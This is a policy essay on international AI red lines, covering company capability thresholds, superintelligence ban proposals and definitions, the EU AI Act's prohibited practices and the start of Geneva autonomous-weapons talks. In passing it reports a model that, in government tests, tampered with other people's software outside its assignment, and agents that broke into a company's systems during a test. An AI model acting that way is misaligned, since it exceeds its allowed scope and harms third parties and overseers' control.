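Leading AI companies have already set written thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the campaign's organizers regard as a starting point for a treaty. Reaching a threshold normally obliges a company to add protections. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes OpenAI's policy that if a model reached its top rating, "Critical", the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. For cyberattack, a model is rated Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

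On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers its full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

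A treaty based on IDAIS's cyber line would probably have forbidden Astra, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. OpenAI could have argued that the line covers only attacks that cause serious losses, but a model that can break into critical systems can presumably cause them. When the ban applied would have depended on who had the burden of proof. IDAIS puts it on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. Under that rule, OpenAI's admission on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the rating would have been enough to stop Astra, more than three weeks before the company reached a conclusion.

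By then, however, Astra existed. A treaty could have required OpenAI to delete the weights, but as Barnett points out, nobody knows how to verify deletion. To stop a model before it is fully trained, a capability ban would need tests on partly trained versions, which MIRI's draft allows inspectors to request.

The Global Call's wording would have led to a different result. It forbids "uncontrolled" release, and OpenAI could have pointed to its refusals and its limited group of testers as controls. The dispute would then have been entirely about whether those controls were good enough. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In 29.2 percent of the simulated runs, the model tampered with software that others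 would install, although nobody had requested the attack and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent. These results concern what Astra does as well as what it can do, and they show how much a ban on behavior would depend on filters, since someone who stole the model could run it without them.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with new kinds. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company treated CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

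That phrase comes close to IDAIS's "substantially increase the ability of actors". If the ban covers the model itself, Anthropic's own assessment suggests that Mythos 5 had crossed the Beijing line. If it covers the model together with its safeguards, Mythos 5 could be legal for as long as the safeguards held. A treaty that set the threshold at CB-1 and assessed the model without its safeguards would have prohibited Mythos 5, while a CB-2 threshold would have allowed it. A CB-2 threshold would also allow a good deal of help with known weapons, which are already dangerous.

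Both companies wrote their own thresholds, tested their own models against them and decided what to do about the results. The Athens experts wanted regulators to begin by checking whether companies keep such commitments. This would be quicker than agreeing on new thresholds, but companies can rewrite their commitments. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a treaty, an outside body would have to run or at least check the tests, and the thresholds would have to be the same for everyone.

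### Vague lines and lines already crossed

Critics of the Global Call object that a red line should be an identifiable point at which governments take drastic action, and that most of the Call's examples have no such point. For example, models get steadily better at the skills involved in replication, with no obvious place to stop them. Some of the lines may already have been crossed. People already use AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans, and today's models arguably give some help with weapons. The critics add that signatories who agree on such loose wording may later discover that they wanted different things.

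The campaign's defenders reply that the call was only a first step and that scientists and diplomats should write the definitions. They accept that a threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants also set a tolerable chance of disaster, and regulators might reasonably have set it ten times higher or lower. A technical body could update an AI treaty's thresholds without changing the treaty.

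Some of their examples are quite precise. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement is that AI brings about a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A treaty body could apply this threshold if it could agree on what a generation is, but the threshold would be met only after the acceleration had gone on for months.

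The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, because aviation regulators can check a claimed probability of disaster against records of millions of flights and known rates of engine failure. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to check, though it would still have to measure the right thing. It would also matter less if the cutoff were arbitrary, just as a speed limit can work even though the danger doesn't suddenly change at exactly that speed.

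*AI governance through global red lines* recommends identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behavior, then using particular cases to narrow the gray area between them. Once a line is precise enough to test, developers would have to prove that their systems don't cross it. The article concedes that developers of current language models probably can't. Nobody can trace in detail why such a model gives a particular answer, and people who search hard enough keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards. The article argues that developers who can't provide this proof should redesign their systems, because the safety people need doesn't depend on what engineers currently know how to build.

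That position is coherent, but if no developer could prove that a language model will never help with a weapon, requiring proof would turn the red lines into a ban on language models in general, including ones that are probably harmless. A lower standard of proof would allow those models, but also some dangerous ones. Governments would have to choose between these errors even after agreeing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

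### The end-of-2026 deadline

The campaign's organizers suggested that governments endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Eighty-six countries signed the summit's declaration, but it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed, though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants at a meeting in Geneva later that year were still pressing for agreed red lines.

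The closest proposal to a capability red line came in September from the leaders of Finland and Norway. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold wouldn't trigger a ban. The statement doesn't specify the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China was among the 22 leaders who first endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

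On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. The evaluations will focus particularly on cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which are the subjects of the Beijing red lines. But the signatories didn't commit to abandoning a model that performs badly in them. French President Emmanuel Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to access markets, dpa-AFX reported. IDAIS proposed something similar in 2024, with an international audit of each country's rules.

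Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to set up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be a structure for countries to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the hosts' closing declaration a political appeal and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

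The summit did not produce the agreement that the Global Call wanted, and it wasn't meant to. The campaign also had a more modest goal for 2026, which was either the start of a UN resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement opening talks on a binding treaty. None of these meetings produced either. The last event on the Athens experts' list for the year was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and an enforceable agreement by then was very unlikely.

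Most of the Athens experts expected governments to avoid binding international limits for now, and recommended putting red lines into procurement rules, financing terms and model laws that countries could adapt. Mottley proposed something similar in Bridgetown. She wants Barbados to require, as a condition of purchase, that it can switch off any AI system it buys.

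## Superintelligence: the call of October 2025 to prohibit it

The Global Call's examples of red lines include particular abilities and uses, but not superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, a month after that campaign began, the Future of Life Institute published a signed appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

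Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own account of the launch, also lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed.

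The signatories don't all want the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If he is right, scientists could never agree that it was controllable, and the ban would be permanent.

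The statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many of them could disagree, or which countries' publics have to approve. The institute polled Americans and found that 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported today's unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because some of the 95 percent who didn't support the status quo may be undecided or want only modest rules.

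Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty, are more specific about when governments might end it. They suggest waiting for several years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

### Better than humans at how many tasks

The one-sentence appeal doesn't define superintelligence. A note above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but Hardin's account requires only "most cognitive tasks".

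In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

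The sponsors seem to have changed their definition before the launch. The one in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader than the one in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes an older Senate bill that would have the government evaluate systems that approach superintelligence rather than ban them.

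| Source | Performance required | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all |
| Hardin | Better than all humans | Most |
| Scher and colleagues, introduction | Substantially smarter than humans | All |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Equal to humans or better | "A broad range" |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, in Common Dreams | Better than humans | Most domains |
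| S. 2938, in Legisletter | Equal to humans or better | Most domains |

The summary's definition might cover chatbots already on sale, which can translate, write code and explain contracts about as well as many people. It would also cover any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. Since the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, companies might have to delete existing products. The later wording is narrower, but it still leaves unclear whether a system must exceed a typical person or the best expert.

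A definition that requires superiority at *every* task has the opposite fault. A system with a 99 percent chance of beating the best human at each of 100 independent tasks would have only about a 37 percent chance of winning all of them, so it would usually escape the ban. A developer could also escape the ban by deliberately leaving in one harmless weakness.

Nobody could apply any of these definitions to a system before it was built, and even once it was built, examiners would need an agreed list of tasks. A developer who wanted to obey the law would have to guess from earlier models whether the next one would count as superintelligence.

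### Definitions by danger and by design

MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI whose superhuman cognitive performance is great enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The Sanders-Casar bill has a similar alternative test, covering AI able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

This definition leaves out a system that outperforms everyone at mathematics but couldn't hurt anybody. It is even harder to apply than a list of tasks, because no one can safely test whether a system meets it, even after the system exists. Examiners could test separate skills, such as breaking into computers or designing a virus, and then guess whether the system could combine them. Whether a system meets the definition would also depend on the rest of the world. If governments built much better defenses against pandemics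 and cyberattacks, a system that had met the definition might no longer meet it, although its weights hadn't changed. Scher and colleagues call the definition operational but give no procedure for applying it.

Aguirre's test in *Keep the Future Human* is whether a single system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. This test is easier to apply in advance. Developers partly determine how general a model will be when they choose its training data, and California's law already identifies foundation models by their broad data and general design. Developers also decide whether to train a model to work for long periods without supervision. An inspector could find evidence of both choices in a training plan.

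Intelligence is harder to judge from a plan. An inspector could estimate it from the planned computation and the results of similar models, but such estimates are prone to error. Autonomy can also increase later, when a customer connects the model to tools and lets it run.

The three-part test covers more than superintelligence, since a system could meet it by being autonomous, general and about as capable as a skilled person. Aguirre intends this, and his subtitle calls for closing the gates to "AGI and Superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at a human level across all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues also want to stop development before AGI can automate AI research, because that automation might quickly produce superintelligence. S. 2938 describes the most worrying systems in terms close to Aguirre's, but adds the potential to modify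 themselves to escape human control.

### Presuming the aim

Article I of the MIRI draft forbids states to develop or "seek to" develop superintelligence. Proving what a developer sought would be difficult. A company could claim that it only wanted a better coding assistant, and its engineers might believe that.

Article II therefore presumes that if a developer works without explicit authorization from the treaty's technical body and violates the draft's compute limits, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If a company secretly trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the ceiling, other states would have to show only that the run was too large and unauthorized. The same run would have been legal if the company had obtained an exemption beforehand.

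The secret run would violate the training ban in Article IV even without the presumption, which matters mainly for how other states may respond. Scher and colleagues would have them begin with diplomacy and sanctions against anyone working toward superintelligence, and escalate to disrupting the project if necessary. The presumption prevents a government from delaying this response by arguing about what the model was for. It could also lead states to sabotage a data center that was only forecasting the weather. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, which Scher and colleagues hope will prevent unnecessary action.

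The clause is unclear about how minor a violation it covers. A university's small cluster could pass the approval threshold in a week or two. If "limits" includes the approval requirement, a laboratory that forgot to apply for approval would legally count as trying to build superintelligence.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reduces that risk a little. If a developer applies for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the treaty's agency doesn't answer or ask for more time within 30 days, the run is approved. Exemptions need the votes of two thirds of a 15-member council, so the United States and China alone couldn't decide who gets one.

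The presumption has a partial parallel in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspectors to infer purpose from the "types and quantities" of a chemical. In both cases, outsiders can rely on a measurable amount instead of trying to prove intent.

Chemical inspectors compare the amount of a chemical with the owner's stated purpose, so a plastics factory can use its sales records to justify a large amount of chlorine. The presumption clause in the MIRI draft doesn't provide for an explanation afterward.

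A large amount of computation is also weaker evidence of intent than a large amount of nerve agent. Dozens of models had already exceeded the ceiling when MIRI proposed it, and none was a superintelligence. Some of their developers openly hoped to build one eventually, but others were making ordinary commercial products. The presumption would therefore often be wrong about what developers want, but it is easier to defend as a rule that makes whoever breaks the limit bear the risk of a mistake.

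The presumption also depends entirely on the training limits. If researchers pursued superintelligence by a method that needed little computation, other states would still have to prove that the researchers had that aim or had broken the separate ban on research.

### Banning an outcome that nobody can measure

Schuett's objection that "AI" is too vague a term for a law applies even more strongly to "superintelligence", because a court interpreting "AI" can at least examine existing systems, whereas no superintelligence exists.

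Scher and colleagues concede part of this, calling superintelligence "a moving target" and admitting that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. They reply that a treaty can state its aim broadly and then use limits that inspectors can check. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose first article forbids nuclear-armed states to help others obtain nuclear weapons. The treaty doesn't define "nuclear weapon", but each country agrees on the details of inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

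Their other precedent is a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. They cite it as an example of states acting early against a dangerous new technology, but note that it doesn't stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. They therefore made Article I stricter by also forbidding activities that "materially advance toward ASI".

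These examples show that a treaty can work without a precise definition of its aim if inspectors have something reliable to check. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, but a compute ceiling gives rivals less assurance because a state might stay below it and still build a superintelligence. The laser protocol also depends on a choice that engineers make knowingly, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

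Stating that the ceiling is meant to prevent superintelligence still has some practical value, because officials who review the ceiling would then have reason to lower it as training methods improve.

In March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new AI data centers, which officials can recognize much more easily than a superintelligence. A draft from his office quotes the October statement among the reasons for the bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). His September bill would ban superintelligence itself, but the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would probably be the main restriction until the new department wrote its rules.

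### "Super intelligence" as a government term

The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake" and that American documents would use "super intelligence" instead. On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Both men were talking about AI in general. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the term already had a technical meaning.

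Trump signed an executive order on 29 September giving AI a new name. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces its instruction that agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, reports and other documents that aren't laws. The order's term includes everything in the existing legal definition of AI, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people set, which could include a spam filter. Existing laws and regulations still use the term AI.

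The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition must reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*). That might be reasonable for a general name, but a ban needs a threshold that doesn't rise whenever a company releases a better model.

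On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its other title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commit companies that train and deploy "frontier models" to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, but not to any limit on how capable their models become.

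The new name is also being used in diplomacy. On 25 September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said that both sides had agreed to the term, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

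The difference would matter a great deal in a prohibition, though it hardly matters for talks about AI in general. If negotiators copied the current American usage into a treaty without defining the term themselves, a ban on "super intelligence" could be read as a ban on all AI.

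## Uses: the prohibited practices of the EU AI Act

A ban on uses doesn't require anyone to measure how capable a system is, because it names things that people may not do with AI. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the best-known binding example, and its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission (2025) describes the prohibited practices as posing unacceptable risks to fundamental rights and EU values. The original list has eight:

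- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to similar effect;
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior or personality and then treating them badly without justification or in an unrelated setting;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
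- building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions.

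None of these prohibitions depends on how much computation went into a model or who holds its weights. The same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. For example, an employer may not use AI to read its staff's emotions from their faces, but a company testing an advertisement on volunteers might be allowed to. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that even using a system the Act regulates as "high-risk" can be a prohibited practice if the use meets all the conditions.

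### Selling, putting into service and using

Seven of the eight bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it to a customer for first use or starting to use it oneself, so the bans also apply to a company that builds a forbidden system in-house and starts using it. The Act doesn't define "use", but according to the Bundesnetzagentur, under the Commission's guidelines it covers any use of a system after it has been placed on the market or put into service.

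The ban on real-time identification covers only use. A company may therefore sell the police a live facial recognition system, and the police are responsible for using it legally.

The prohibited practices do not include development. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems built solely for scientific research and those used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency might legally run live facial recognition that the police could not.

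Exports are another gap. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. A treaty would need to ban transfers to prevent this.

### Manipulation that causes significant harm

To enforce the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to prove five things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
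2. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behavior materially.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

If a shop's chatbot falsely tells customers that only one sweater is left, the claim is deceptive and may change what they buy. But an unwanted sweater is hardly significant harm, so ordinary consumer law has to deal with the case. The harm would be much easier to prove if a chatbot used the same trick to sell pensioners a worthless investment. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reports that websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money, which is broader than the ban itself.

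The fourth element is hard to prove because nobody can observe what a customer would otherwise have done, though a company's own experiments could help. If 4 percent of customers buy after an honest message and 6 percent after a deceptive one, the deception accounts for about a third of the second group's purchases, even though nobody can tell which ones. The ban covers distorting a group's behavior as well as one person's, so such evidence might be enough.

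The words "or effect" in the second element are useful because an AI system trained to increase sales may learn manipulative methods that nobody asked for. But a company could use "purposefully" in the first element to argue that it never intended them. The Act also sets no figures for "materially", "appreciably" or "significant". heise online's *AI Act in practice* reports that such open wording has left companies and public authorities unsure what is legal. The Commission's guidelines give examples but aren't binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

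### Live identification by the police

The ban on real-time identification is narrower than a ban on facial recognition. It covers systems that identify people from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. It therefore doesn't cover unlocking a phone with one's face. It also doesn't cover searching yesterday's video for a suspect, which the Act regulates separately as high-risk. Police can't make a live system legal by adding a short delay, because the definition of "real-time" includes short delays.

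The police may still identify people live where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

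These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law permitting them, and a country's law may be stricter than the Act. The police must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start immediately, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the data.

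For instance, if a child disappears in a crowded station, police in a country with such a law could get permission to search the live camera feeds for that child's face. They couldn't use the same cameras, software and model to look for known pickpockets, because pickpocketing isn't on the list of crimes.

Whether this technology is legal depends on its purpose, as with chlorine under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but here a judge normally examines the purpose beforehand. The purpose is hard for anyone else to check because people who see a camera can't tell which faces the software is set to find, so supervisory authorities have to rely on the police's own records.

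### The two bans added in 2026

The Act's original list of bans didn't cover apps that turn ordinary photographs of real people into nude images. The Commission confirmed in March 2026 that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, according to Bertuzzi's *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, supported a new ban in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) because existing law, such as the Digital Services Act, deals mainly with how these images spread on platforms. The Commission's proposal for amending the Act did not include this ban. Governments and the European Parliament each added one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

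The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final wording of the two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law gives a defense. Such a defense can cover police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

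Both bans apply to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, if the system is intended to produce this material. They also apply to the provider if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and producing the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. The user breaks either ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the material.

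| Situation | Provider | Professional user who makes the material |
|---|---|---|
| An app intended for undressing people in photographs | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |
| A general image generator that readily does this and lacks adequate safeguards | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |
| A generator with adequate safeguards that the user gets around | Complies, if it also corrects misuse that it learns of | Breaks the ban |

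The word "professional" appears in the last column because the Act's duties on users don't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who makes such a picture of a classmate at home may be committing a crime under national law, but doesn't break Article 5. In practice, these bans apply more broadly to providers than to users.

Euronews (2026) reported in May that the provisional deal would make developers of large AI models directly responsible if people used their systems to create nude images without consent. The final text is narrower. Providers with adequate safeguards comply even if someone gets around the safeguards. The text also applies to AI "systems", which in the Act are things people can operate, with a model as one component. A company that offers an image generator built on its own model is the provider of that system, but a company that only supplies the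 model to other businesses probably isn't.

The European Union lists possible safeguards, including removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers will therefore have to improve them as better ones appear, even if the law is not amended. The regulation bans releasing a system without safeguards, but it expressly lets providers develop the technical ability to generate images.

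### Fines and enforcement

Article 99 of the Act sets its highest fines for prohibited practices, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is *lower*. A start-up with €1 million in turnover could therefore pay at most €70,000 for selling an undressing app, although authorities could also take the app off the market. The 2026 amendments extended the rule for smaller firms to somewhat larger ones, except for prohibited practices.

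Each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, so the police, to whom the ban on live identification mainly applies, may face no fine in some countries.

National authorities enforce most of Article 5, and the European Data Protection Supervisor also has a role, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Since the amendments, the Commission's AI Office has generally supervised a system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The office can enter business premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. National authorities remain responsible for an independent undressing app built on someone else's open model.

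There has been little enforcement so far. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, national authorities' enforcement and fining powers date from August 2026, a year and a half after the first bans took effect. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists investigations of sexualized AI images by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators. These investigations began before the new bans applied, so they must rest on other laws.

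### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Article 5 is typical of how governments prohibit AI. In their August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries or territories without a leading AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills, recording each relevant provision separately and noting where a search had found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

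Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. The study found 127 prohibitions, which it sorted by what they target:

| Target | Number | Share in binding law | Share naming a way to detect violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability | 24 | A fifth | Two fifths |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | Not given | Not given |

Prohibitions addressed use nearly four times as often as capability. These counts don't measure how strong or important each rule is, and Schwab and colleagues warn against generalizing from their nonrandom sample, which leaves out the United States, China, and all military and national security rules. Still, the gap is too large to be an accident of counting, and it fits their explanation that governments prohibit most where criminal law or online safety rules already give them the means.

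Few of the prohibitions address the catastrophic dangers that most treaty proposals are about. The study found one concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber abilities. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold. Several governments address loss of control, but their rules have little in common. New South Wales, for example, asks about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, while India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions. Negotiators could base a treaty on shared national practice for surveillance and manipulation, but not for weapons.

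Detection is also weak. According to Schwab and colleagues, 56 percent of the prohibitions don't specify who would detect a violation. Only 14 percent of the rest, or about eight prohibitions, name a monitor other than the regulated party. Outright bans do worse than conditional ones. Of the 39 outright bans, 27 specify no means of detection, mostly because they appear in criminal laws and ethics charters that rely on complaints.

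### Whether a ban on uses comes too late

Bans on uses have several advantages. Banning one use of a photo-editing model leaves it available for others, such as trying on clothes or simulating surgery, whereas banning the model would remove them all. Police, courts and consumer authorities already know how to investigate what people do. A ban on a use also remains effective when algorithmic progress makes the model behind it cheaper to train, while a compute threshold becomes weaker. Countries that host no leading developer can still regulate what happens on their territory. Schwab and colleagues set out the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that such countries should concentrate on deployment because they have little hope of constraining American companies' development of AI.

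However, authorities can usually enforce a ban on use only after someone has broken it. That may be tolerable for social scoring, where a regulator can stop the practice and a court can compensate people. Such a ban would be a poor defense against an engineered pandemic, because punishing the culprit would not undo the deaths.

Some harm also happens before a product is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. Article 5 doesn't mention cyberattacks, and the Act generally excludes testing before release. A ban on uses would also do little about a company that lost control of a model in its own laboratory, or a thief who copied the weights before launch.

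A list of forbidden uses also goes out of date. The European Commission has to review the EU's list every year, but it missed the first deadline, in August 2025. Only new legislation can add a practice, and the ban on undressing apps came 22 months after the original eight bans. The Commission has since marked self-help and emotional support chatbots for further monitoring, according to the Portuguese government's digitalGOV. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this delay by listing permitted purposes. That would be hard to do for general-purpose AI, because its legitimate purposes are too varied to list.

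Defenders of use bans can reply that many of them apply before any harm occurs. Most of Article 5 forbids selling a system as well as using it. The 2026 additions go further and come close to regulating a capability, because a company with an ordinary image generator has to find out what it can produce and add safeguards before putting it on the market. A treaty could use the same wording for weapons and forbid the release of any system that would foreseeably and repeatedly help people make a nerve agent, unless it had adequate safeguards.

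Such a rule would be considerably better than waiting for an attack, but it would still depend on the safeguards working. The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" would also be hard to apply to open models, because regulators would have to decide whether fine-tuning away a model's refusals is a significant modification. If it is, a developer could release a model that almost any competent engineer could adapt for making weapons, but if it isn't, the rule might forbid the release of any open model that knows how to make them.

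## Autonomous weapons: the talks in Geneva

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed one such use, autonomous weapons, since 2014 and have been trying to write rules for it. Once somebody activates these weapons, they select and attack targets without further human action.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol that all the others want.

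### A definition by function

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has done most of the drafting. Its December 2025 working draft, the *Rolling text*, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

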